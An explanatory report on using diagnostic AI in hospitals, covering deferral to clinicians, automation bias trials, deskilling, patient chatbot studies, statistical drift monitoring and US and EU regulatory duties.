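In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues compared CoDoC with British breast screening, in which two people read each mammogram. On past cases, CoDoC would have reduced false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%.

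This kind of rule does not solve the problem of OOD cases with high scores. Suppose the top band in the table contains 1,000 past cases, 20 of them OOD. The system could get 16 of those 20 wrong and still be right on 93% of the band, so the rule would keep leaving such patients to the system.

Calculations from past cases also assume that a clinician who receives a deferred case decides as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 US clinicians. The clinicians treated patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician treated three patients without AI, then six with AI predictions. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see either every prediction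 or only the correct ones, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones.

On the conditions the AI tended to get wrong, treatment decisions were 62% accurate without AI, 50% when clinicians saw the wrong prediction and 55% when the AI deferred, so deferral recovered less than half of the loss. Fatigue could explain some of the remaining gap, because the cases without AI always came first.

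The type of error also changed when the AI deferred, with clinicians more often failing to treat a condition the patient had, especially if they had never used AI in their own practice. Perhaps they took the missing prediction to mean that the AI had found nothing, although they had all ticked a box confirming that it might defer whether or not it had judged the condition to be present. The AI also showed its predictions for the patient's other conditions, and a clinician who has just read that pneumonia is likely may look less hard for heart failure. A hospital could avoid this by withholding all predictions for a flagged patient, but the trial did not test that.

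The trial's deferral mechanism was unrealistically good because the researchers used the confirmed diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. A real detector would miss some wrong predictions, so the benefit would probably be smaller.

### Wrong answers that get past the clinician

The invented hospital's software produces an average of 93.5 unflagged wrong answers a month. About 37 of them reach patients if clinicians reject 60%, and about 65 if they reject only 30%. The number of patients who receive a wrong diagnosis can rise by 75% without any change to the software, so the hospital needs to measure how often its clinicians catch errors.

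Clinicians miss some of these errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when their own judgement or the evidence contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. At those rates, between 51 and 75 of the hospital's 93.5 errors would reach patients. However, the AI was fictitious, and the radiologists had no record of its performance beyond the first ten cases.

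Newer studies use real LLMs. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. After recording each answer, they saw CORA's answer and citations and could change their own. CORA is an LLM system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians' accuracy rose from 71% to 83%.

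When the physicians were right at first and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 31 of 48 decisions (65%). This rate leaves out the decisions in which both were wrong at first. The published counts imply that there were 44 of these and that the physicians corrected none of them. Overall, they gave the right final answer in 31 of the 92 decisions in which CORA was wrong (34%). A hospital estimating how many errors will reach patients should use the 34%, since a patient gets the wrong diagnosis whether the doctor gave in to the AI or was already wrong.

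Physicians were much more likely to keep their own right answer when they thought that none of CORA's sources supported its wrong answer (23 of 25 decisions) than when they thought that at least one did (8 of 23). These groups are small, and because the citations were not assigned at random, some physicians may have judged a source more favourably because the answer had already convinced them. Still, a wrong answer with a plausible reference is harder to stop than one without, so the checks on sources described in the previous section also affect how well the human check works.

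Physicians trained to question AI advice can still be misled by it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases after a 20-hour course on using and questioning LLMs. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group given sound advice, compared with 76.1% in the group whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

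The trial's results do not include how often the physicians rejected a wrong recommendation, but they allow a rough estimate. If the second group was also right in 90.5% of the cases with sound advice, it must have been right in about 62% of those with flawed advice. Since some physicians never looked at the advice, the figure was probably lower among those who did.

### Errors that clinicians would have made anyway

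A doctor who agrees with a wrong AI might have made the same mistake without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) compared doctors who could see an AI's suggestions during a consultation with doctors from whom they were hidden. The final diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion in 57% of cases when the doctors could see it and 40% when they could not. With only 51 cases in the first group, the difference could be due to chance.

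*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a similar pattern among pathologists. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and the pathologists agreed with it in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, they had also been wrong without the AI, so it changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one in only 12. The AI did little harm here, but the pathologists provided little protection against its errors, since they disagreed with only 27 of its 120 wrong diagnoses (23%).

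The slides that confused the AI were apparently hard for people too, but this may not be true of OOD cases. A doctor might immediately recognise a common childhood disease that a system trained on adults gets wrong, but both might miss a disease that is rare everywhere. The hospital should therefore measure the catch rate separately for each kind of OOD case.

The check can also work well. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial of Google's AMIE, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. They usually spotted the invented content, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall with AMIE than without it. But many of the hallucinations were mild, such as a wrong assumption about the patient's sex, which is easier to notice than a diagnosis of the wrong rare disease.

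### Rejecting correct advice

Telling clinicians to be more suspicious can also cause harm, because most of the 865 answers are correct. Suppose a training course raises the share of wrong answers that clinicians reject from 30% to 60%. If they replace each one with the right diagnosis, this prevents 28 errors a month. But if the course also raises the share of correct answers that they wrongly reject from 1% to 5%, it causes 31 new errors, and patients are slightly worse off.

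Clinicians sometimes reject good advice from an AI. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 readings of ear images. They were right in 96% of the 395 readings in which they then accepted the AI's diagnosis, but in only 32% of the 104 in which they rejected it. Even otology professors were right in only 11 of the 26 readings in which they overruled the AI.

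*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found that examiners looking for early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus disregarded correct AI advice and made a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. A hospital should therefore track how often doctors reject correct advice as well as how often they accept wrong advice, since a doctor who rejected everything would score well on caught errors alone.

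### Physicians with and without an LLM in Pakistan

The strongest case for letting clinicians use an LLM despite these errors comes from another trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (2025). All participants first took a course on LLMs, which lasted at least 10 hours according to the trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025). LUMS, the university in Lahore that led the work, reports that among the 58 participants, physicians with access to GPT-4o then scored 71% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43% for those with only conventional resources.

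The gain of 28 percentage points is much larger than the 7 to 10 point improvement among American physicians who used an LLM in a trial described below, but those physicians started from 75% and had less room to improve. The results in Pakistan suggest that an LLM may help most where doctors have little time and few specialists to ask. The lead researcher told CW Pakistan that the findings should apply to other countries with similar constraints, but that other models still need testing.

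GPT-4o scored higher still when it worked alone, so on average the physicians lost some of its accuracy by overruling or misusing it. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a doctor and an AI together will do better than either alone. But the result does not justify removing the physicians, because the trial used written cases, which suit an LLM, and did not concentrate on OOD cases, where a human check matters most.

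### Loss of skill

Deferral works only if clinicians can still diagnose without the system. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to point out polyps during colonoscopy. They compared 1,443 examinations done without the AI, some before its introduction and some after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

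The true drop could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors were very experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The Hospitalist quotes the researchers as saying that the decline appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, which makes it less likely that one badly run clinic caused it.

The main objection is that the study was observational. It compared different patients at different times, so something other than the AI may also have changed. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found 31% lower odds of detecting an adenoma after exposure to AI, but they could not adjust for everything. The Decoder adds that the study covered only one AI system and only experts, so it cannot show how trainees would be affected. Trainees might lose less skill because they have less to begin with, or they might never develop it.

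The study also does not show whether the doctors lost skill or paid less attention. Doctors who are used to seeing a box around each polyp may search the screen less carefully without one. If so, they might recover quickly once they know about the effect. In either case, the invented hospital's 135 flagged patients would be the first to suffer, because the system leaves them to doctors who are used to its help.

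### A system that asks more questions

An LLM can ask the clinician for missing facts before it answers. The BODHI method uses prompts to make models express doubt and ask questions (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). Lange and colleagues published it in March 2026 after testing it on 200 written cases from HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations. With BODHI, the share of GPT-4.1-mini's responses that included an appropriate clarifying question rose from 7.8% to 97.3%, according to Critical Data's *BODHI Framework*. Its overall score for response quality rose by 16.6 percentage points.

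GPT-4o-mini also asked questions in 73.5% of its responses, up from none, but its quality score rose by only 2.2 points. Asking more questions does not always make responses much better.

A model that asks a question in 97% of its responses may not distinguish well between complete cases and those with missing facts. Busy doctors could start ignoring the questions, just as they ignore alarms that go off too often. The experiment involved no clinicians or patients, so nobody knows whether they would answer the questions correctly or whether the final diagnoses would improve. Critical Data calls the results preliminary.

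The model's questions are likely to be of only limited help in an out-of-distribution (OOD) case, because they cannot make up for missing training data. A series of sensible questions may even convince the doctor that the model understands the case.

### Patients on their own

A patient using a chatbot at home has to decide which facts to give it and has no clinician to check its answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in medical scenarios, such as being a student with a sudden, severe headache. The participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most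 people meant a web search or their own knowledge.

| | LLM alone | People using an LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with an LLM. The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do.

The accuracy fell in two stages. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because people left out important facts. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the information needed. Then about half of the people who had seen a relevant condition left it out of their answer. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only about a third of the suggestions were correct, so people had to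 choose among them without the knowledge to do so.

Small differences in wording could also change the model's advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms. The model correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. One participant explained a decision by saying the AI "seemed pretty confident".

The experiment ran between August and October 2024, and current models are much stronger. They may ask better questions, which would help with the missing facts, but a stronger model does not by itself make patients better at choosing between its suggestions. The participants had no real symptoms and received £2.25 each, so they may have put in less effort than a worried patient would. Bean and colleagues add that the scenarios involved common conditions and that results might differ for rare ones. Adam Mahdi,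 one of the researchers, argues in a University of Oxford statement (2026) that such systems need testing with diverse, real users, much as new medicines need clinical trials.

Bean and colleagues replaced the users with LLMs, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of conversations. Their results for individual scenarios had no relation to those of real people, so a developer who tested only with simulated patients would not have learned which scenarios caused trouble for real users.

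Where care is scarce, a chatbot should be compared with whatever the patient would otherwise have. A woman who lives a day's journey from a clinic has to decide whether her child's fever justifies the trip, and a chatbot that is often wrong may still be better than guessing. If its advice leads her to go when she would have stayed at home, it may save the child's life. Banning chatbots from answering health questions would remove this chance without giving her access to a doctor.

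The evidence for this argument is incomplete. The Oxford participants were in the UK and had access to good websites in their own language, so the trial cannot show what happens where people lack such websites. The gains in Pakistan were among physicians, not patients using an LLM alone. Where one nurse or doctor serves many villages, those results support giving the LLM to that person first. A chatbot for patients without a clinician should at least ask about danger signs, tell people when to travel despite the cost, and avoid reassuring them when it cannot identify the cause.

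### Setting up the daily check

The most common advice is for clinicians to form their own view before seeing the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested whether the order matters with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's opinion before giving their own scored 85%, and those who gave theirs first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first did better on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts of the test that matter most for treatment.

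This is evidence that judging a case before seeing the AI's advice doesn't always produce better diagnoses. But the researchers did not plant any errors in the advice, and the AI scored close to 90% alone, so following it was usually a good strategy. Judging first is meant to protect patients when the AI is wrong, but it isn't enough by itself. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also answered first and still gave up about a third of their correct answers when CORA disagreed.

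The order affects the AI as well. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who answered first pasted their diagnoses into the chat along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had not seen them. A second opinion that copies the first provides little protection, so the hospital's software should send the case to the AI without the doctor's diagnosis and compare the two only when both are complete. If the hospital also records the doctor's first diagnosis, it can see how often the AI leads a doctor to change a right answer to a wrong one.

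Seeing an LLM's reasoning can help doctors reject its wrong diagnoses, depending on the form the reasoning takes. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), radiology readers followed wrong LLM diagnoses in 63% to 80% of cases when the LLM listed possible diseases, but in only about 30% when it explained its reasoning step by step. A step-by-step explanation gives the doctor specific claims to check against the image. But in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, misleading LLM answers often kept physicians from improving their own, and showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce this effect. Doctors may find it hard to spot a bad argument about a disease they hardly know, so for rare diseases the hospital should not rely on the model's explanation alone.

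The screen could show the source passage next to each claim, so that a doctor can see whether it supports the diagnosis without opening a 40-page guideline. Warnings about the AI's reliability can also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), one group of physicians saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating of three other LLMs. When half of the recommendations were wrong, this group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than a group without these cues. However, if all three LLMs lack knowledge of the same rare disease, the light may be green for a wrong answer.

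These checks take time. The physicians in Everett and colleagues' study spent 10 to 12 minutes on a case. At that pace, checking 865 answers would take the invented hospital more than 150 hours a month, roughly one full-time doctor's hours. If the hospital bought the system to save that time, it will be tempted to cut each check to a few seconds. More time does not guarantee better judgement, though. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a pathology study in which AI advice that matched a pathologist's own mistake made the mistake more persistent, and time pressure weakened this effect. The hospital should set aside time for specific tasks, such as looking for findings that contradict the diagnosis, and test whether this catches more errors.

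To protect their skills, doctors can regularly work without the AI, for example one day in five. The hospital can then compare their results with those from before it introduced the system. The Decoder reports that experts recommend such practice, but the Polish study did not test how much would be enough. The hospital should choose days when a second doctor can review difficult cases, so that patients don't receive worse care.

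The hospital can measure the catch rate by giving clinicians test cases with known errors. These should be past patients' records, used in a separate exercise so that a planted error never reaches someone waiting for treatment. If clinicians catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could be from 36% to 81%, a range too wide to be useful. If they catch 60 of 100, the range is about 50% to 70%. Most of the advice in the exercise should be correct, as it is on the ward, because people who expect every second answer to be wrong will check more carefully. Some errors should involve rare diseases and be presented with high confidence and a respectable citation.

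Clinicians should also find out which errors they missed. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat a series of fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly divided into those sensitive to a medicine and those not. Both groups responded equally well, and the physicians had difficulty learning this even though they saw enough patient responses to work it out. Experience with the system may therefore not be enough to teach doctors where it fails, so the hospital should review the missed errors with them case by case.

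## Monitoring the system in use, and who is required to do it

A hospital tests a diagnostic system on the patients, equipment and software it has at the time. As these change, the system can become less accurate without its answers looking any different. Someone therefore has to keep checking it, but the law only partly specifies who must do this.

### Why a system that passed its tests can fail later

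The same blood sample may give a slightly different value when a laboratory buys a new analyser or opens a new batch of test chemicals. Li and Plebani (2026), in *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*, warn that a model trained on one analyser may do worse on another, even if the test has the same name and unit. They also list changes in patient mix, coding and how staff take samples. If a hospital starts to code mild infections as sepsis, its records show more sepsis although the patients are no sicker.

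The supplier of an LLM product may replace the underlying model, and the new version may answer the same question differently. The material the product searches also changes. In the bixonimania experiment, two blog posts were apparently enough to change a chatbot's answers within weeks.

A hospital can separate these causes from changes in its patients by running the same set of, say, 200 past cases through the system every week. Because the cases never change, a lasting change in the answers must come from the model, its settings or the material it searches. Each case needs several runs, because an LLM's answers also vary by chance.

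### What to watch

| Signal | Possible warning | When the hospital has it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | More blood values are missing, or images are darker | At once |
| Outputs | The share of X-rays labelled "pneumonia" doubles | At once |
| Confidence | Many more answers score above 90% | At once |
| Abstentions | The detector flags 200 cases a month instead of 135 | At once |
| Cited sources | More answers rely on the open web | At once |
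| Overrides | Doctors reject far more answers, or hardly any | Within hours or days |
| Confirmed diagnoses | More answers turn out to be wrong | After days to months |

Only the last row measures errors directly. The others are quick but ambiguous. A fall in overrides, for example, may mean that the system has improved or that doctors have stopped checking it.

In Kopanitsa's study of four systems in routine use, confirmed outcomes typically arrived after 1 to 3 days for a system that warned of sudden deterioration, 3 to 14 days for a sepsis system, and 2 to 8 weeks for a system that helped outpatient doctors diagnose patients. Quickly confirmed cases are often the easy ones, so an audit that counts only those can make the system's performance in the latest month look better than it was. A patient whom the system wrongly reassured may also go to another hospital, so the first hospital never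 learns of the error.

Treatment can also distort the outcome. If a warning prompts a doctor to treat a patient early and the patient recovers, the warning may look like a false alarm.

In the deterioration and sepsis systems, recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes were increasingly missing when the software made its prediction. The missing data was an earlier sign of trouble than the decline in calibration, because it appeared before or alongside that decline and a hospital can count empty fields on the same day.

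Once outcomes are known, AUROC alone can miss a loss of calibration. The sepsis system's AUROC was 80% before launch, 79% in the first six months and 75% after that. Its calibration slope fell much faster, from 0.99 to 0.86 and then 0.69. A slope of 1 means predicted risks are spread as widely as the real ones, and a lower slope means they are too extreme. The system's predicted risks were also too high overall. If both results come from the same statistical fit, a patient given an 80% risk in the later period had a real risk of about 63%. The imaging system's AUROC fell further, from 86% to 79%, but its calibration worsened less, so a hospital needs to track both measures.

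### Two ways to detect a change

A two-sample test checks whether recent cases differ from earlier ones by more than chance would explain. One common version, a permutation test, works like this:

1. Take 200 cases from a period when the system worked well and 200 recent ones.
2. Measure the difference between the groups, for example in the average confidence score.
3. Pool the 400 cases, divide them at random into two groups of 200 and measure the difference again. Repeat this 999 times.
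4. Count how many random divisions, b, produce a difference at least as large as the real one. The p-value is (1 + b)/1,000.

If nine random divisions do so, the p-value is 1%, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

An average can miss some changes. If half the scores rise by 10 points and half fall by 10, the average stays the same. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) gets around this by first turning each case x into a longer list of numbers, φ(x), that also reflects the spread and shape of the data:

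MMD² = ‖average φ(earlier cases) − average φ(recent cases)‖²

The test still compares whole groups. In a sample of 200 cases at the invented hospital, about ten are OOD, and the test may not detect a change confined to those ten.

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up evidence case by case, so it can reveal a small change that lasts. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether its error rate has risen from 13.5% to 20%. The chart starts at zero. Each wrong answer adds ln(20/13.5), or 0.39, and each right answer adds ln(80/86.5), or −0.08:

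S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + w_t)

Here w_t is the value for case t, and S_t is the running total, which never falls below zero. If the error rate is still 13.5%, the values add up to an average of −1.5 per 100 cases, and the total stays near zero. At 20%, they add up to an average of +1.6 per 100 cases, and the total climbs. The hospital raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. It can choose that limit by simulating thousands of charts with an unchanged error rate and checking how often they give a false alarm.

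### Seven hospitals in Toronto

Two-sample tests can run without confirmed outcomes. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tried such a test on records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. Their model estimated the risk that a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. This is a prognosis rather than a diagnosis, but the model used laboratory tests and other record data much as a diagnostic risk model does. The monitoring software applied a two-sample test based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to the model's outputs.

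It detected a shift when patients were under 65, when they came from nursing homes or other acute-care institutions, and when a model trained in community hospitals moved to academic ones. It also detected that one hospital had begun to order fewer BNP blood tests, which help diagnose heart failure, and fewer D-dimer blood tests, which help rule out blood clots. These changes in ordering lowered the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease by 12 percentage points.

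The software found no shift between men and women, or when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which detects heart damage. It also found no shift from COVID-19 when the researchers looked at the whole pandemic period. When they looked at 14 days at a time, it found one in April 2020, during the first wave. A hospital that compares whole years could miss a change that lasts a month.

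The researchers then retrained the model whenever the software detected a shift. During the pandemic, this worked better than retraining at fixed intervals or leaving the model unchanged. The reported gain over the unchanged model, 44 percentage points of AUROC, is hard to believe. AUROC cannot exceed 100%, so the unchanged model would have had to score 56% or less, but it scored between 75% and 87% in the disease groups described in the article. The researchers also seem to have chosen the best retraining settings on the same 18 months they used to measure the gain, which would exaggerate it. It is plausible that retraining after detected shifts helps, but the size of the benefit remains unknown.

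### When a detected change does no harm

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered chest X-rays with ten kinds of change, such as blur, brightness and rotation, at three strengths each. They ran the images through two public classifiers and compared two monitors. One applied maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to the features inside the network, and the other to the network's raw scores. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of the tests and the score monitor in 52%. When the images were unaltered, each monitor gave a false alarm in only one or two of 30 tests per classifier.

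The feature monitor's drawback is that it can raise an alarm when the classifier's outputs have not changed. In a further experiment, the researchers shifted the features only in directions that the classifier's last layer ignores. All 18 outputs stayed the same, so no patient would have received a different answer. The feature monitor still raised an alarm in all six tests, while the score monitor raised none.

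Badea and colleagues also measured how much the altered images worsened the classifiers' Brier scores. The change in the average output probability predicted the worsening best, with less than half the error of guessing the average harm from other alterations. But it was worse than that guess at predicting the loss of AUROC, which a feature-based signal predicted best. Calibration error fell in 22 of the 60 combinations of classifier and alteration.

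The researchers kept the two classifiers even though their AUROCs, 73% and 71%, were below the researchers' own minimum of 75%. They repeated the work with two models that passed 75% and again found that the feature monitor reacted to harmless changes. This time it also missed harmful ones. When the researchers shifted the raw scores directly, the Brier score worsened in the four larger shifts, and the score monitor caught all four but the feature monitor caught none. All of these changes were artificial, so the percentages are not alarm rates for a real hospital.

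Badea and colleagues suggest that a feature alarm can justify checking the scanner and how the software prepares images, even if the system's answers have not changed. An alarm designed to detect harm can justify human review, recalibration or a return to the earlier version. A hospital with a commercial product can normally monitor only the outputs.

### Shared monitoring at two NHS trusts

Few hospitals have the staff to build such monitors themselves. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated test of a shared service at two NHS trusts, which run public hospitals in England. The researchers ran two commercial AI products on 898 old X-rays at one trust and 564 at the other. The software processed the X-rays inside each trust and sent only summary results to a central dashboard, so patient data did not leave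 the hospital. Staff of Newton's Tree, the company that makes the platform, co-wrote the paper.

FAMOS used CUSUM charts to detect a doubling or halving of the odds that each product would report a finding, after allowing for the patient's age and sex. If the expected rate of reported findings among similar patients was 10%, a positive report added 0.60 to the chart for a doubling. If the expected rate was 50%, a positive report added only 0.29, because it was less surprising.

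Both products reported most findings at a stable rate. One began to report a type of lung shadow more often and two changes of the aorta less often, and the other reported more masses in the middle of the chest. Nobody compared these reports with confirmed diagnoses, so the products may have become better, worse or neither. Luis and colleagues also tested many findings without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the four alarms may have occurred by chance.

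A separate check flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays (8.7%) as unusual. The method largely determines that share, because it set its threshold slightly above the 90th percentile of the same images. It would flag a little under a tenth of almost any collection. The article attributes 90% of the flags to real quality problems such as poor positioning, but it gives details for only 66 of the 78 X-rays, or 85%.

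The service also tracked how often eight readers accepted the AI's output. At one trust, trainee radiologists fitted the work around their normal duties, and their acceptance rose from about 70% to just over 80% in ten sessions. At the other, experienced radiographers had time set aside for the work, and their acceptance did not rise. Automation bias or a justified increase in confidence in the AI could explain the difference. No single reader's chart crossed its limit.

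The platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days, and the researchers collected the second trust's data too late, so they could report input and output monitoring for only one trust. A hospital with the same 30-day limit would have no raw monitoring data to examine when a diagnosis arrived eight weeks later.

### How many answers to check each month

None of these monitors can replace a check of the answers themselves. Suppose the invented hospital, before it adds any safeguards, picks cases at random each month and has doctors establish the right diagnosis. The system's usual error rate, p, is 13.5%. With n cases, the upper 95% control limit is

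p + 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Now suppose the true error rate rises to 20%, which means 65 more wrong diagnoses a month.

| Cases checked a month | Upper limit | Errors needed for an alarm | Chance of an alarm that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.2% | 21 | About half (44%) |
| 400 | 16.8% | 68 | 94% |

If the hospital checks 100 cases a month, it has about an 82% chance of at least one alarm within three months. By then, the system may have made almost 200 extra errors. Checking 400 cases a month would reveal the problem much sooner, but at ten minutes a case it would take 67 hours a month. Using a CUSUM chart would also improve detection and take less work, because the chart combines evidence from successive months.

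A random audit also provides little information about OOD patients. If the system's error rate on them rises from 80% to 100%, its overall error rate goes up by only one percentage point, to 14.5%. Even an audit of 400 cases would then raise an alarm in only about one month in eleven. The hospital should therefore audit these patients separately, starting with the cases its detector flags.

Even if nothing changes, the total number of errors crosses the upper limit in about one month in 40, so a hospital has roughly a one-in-four chance of a false alarm each year. If the total is only modestly over the limit, a sensible first response is to check another 300 cases straight away.

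### Stopping the system and tracing its patients

If the system misses several strokes after a scanner update, for example, a doctor on duty should be able to switch it off without waiting for a larger sample or asking the supplier or a committee. The hospital should name who may do this on each shift. Restarting the system can be slower and should require evidence that the fault is gone.

If the fault affects one scanner, the hospital can block that scanner's images instead of switching off the whole system. Kopanitsa lists measures milder than a shutdown, such as repairing the flow of data, changing a threshold or recalibrating, and recommends that the hospital decide in advance which warning leads to which response. The hospital also has to plan who will read the cases while the system is off.

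To find the affected patients, the hospital needs a record of every answer with its time, input, model version, confidence score and sources. It should also record what the doctor decided. Suppose the error rate was 20% for two months, so that about 400 of 2,000 patients received a wrong answer, 130 more than usual. The hospital cannot tell from the log which patients these were, so doctors should first review those for whom a missed disease would be dangerous but still treatable. The hospital should tell patients whose care may have suffered, and send the supplier enough detail to warn other hospitals.

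Retraining the system at this point can create new faults. Subasri and colleagues found that training for too long on recent data made the model lose what it had learned from earlier patients. The more data they added from community hospitals, the worse it performed at academic ones. If a hospital retrains on diagnoses that its doctors took from the system, the new version can also learn the old one's mistakes.

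The remedy should depend on the cause. If laboratory results arrive late, faster delivery helps, and retraining may only adapt the model to bad data. If a disease has become more common but looks the same, recalibration may be enough. When retraining is necessary, Li and Plebani recommend reassessing the system's performance against its intended use. A silent trial can do this if it includes enough rare cases to reveal any that the new version can no longer diagnose.

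### The United States: device or decision support

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis, but a 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinicians. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains the conditions. Exempt software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline, and support a clinician's decision. The clinician must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

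A chest X-ray classifier is a regulated device. A program that reads a written case and gives a doctor a list of possible diagnoses can be exempt, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*. The law firm adds that software that predicts an imminent event is a regulated device, so a sepsis alarm would seem to be one.

The FDA relaxed its reading of these conditions in guidance it issued on 6 January 2026 and replaced on 29 January. It had objected to software that gives a single recommendation instead of several options. It now intends not to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the other conditions hold. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the agency does not define that phrase. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support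 (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes a softer stance within the same overall approach.

The exemption depends on the clinician's review, and the evidence that this review works is mixed. In the dermatology study described earlier, physicians could read CORA's sources but still gave a wrong final answer in most decisions where CORA was wrong.

Under the FDA's reporting rules for regulated devices, a manufacturer normally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, and any malfunction that could cause or contribute to one if it happened again. A hospital has ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer. These rules work better for a broken pump than for a missed diagnosis, which may be discovered months later and look like a doctor's mistake. They do not apply to exempt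 software, so monitoring it is largely up to the hospital and the supplier.

Subasri and colleagues complain that regulation does not clearly define what may change in a system after its authorisation. US law partly addresses this with the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Such a plan could cover retraining on images from a new scanner, but probably not adding a disease to the classifier's list, because that changes what the device is for.

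### The European Union: device rules now, AI rules later

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its manufacturer intends for diagnosis. The manufacturer must collect data on how the software performs in use and report serious incidents to the national authority. Most diagnostic AI also needs approval from an independent assessment body before sale, which makes it "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act.

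The AI Act adds duties for the supplier and the hospital. Article 14 requires the supplier to design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, ignore its output and stop it. Article 72 requires the supplier to monitor the system after sale. Under Article 26, a hospital must assign oversight to trained people with the authority to act, follow the system's operation and suspend it if it appears dangerous. It must also keep the automatic logs for at least six months, which would have prevented the data loss in the FAMOS study.

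These duties do not yet apply. An amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports, and postponed them. According to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator, the new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for uses that the Act lists in its Annex III, among them systems that triage emergency patients;
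- **2 August 2028** for AI in products under other EU safety laws, which include medical devices.

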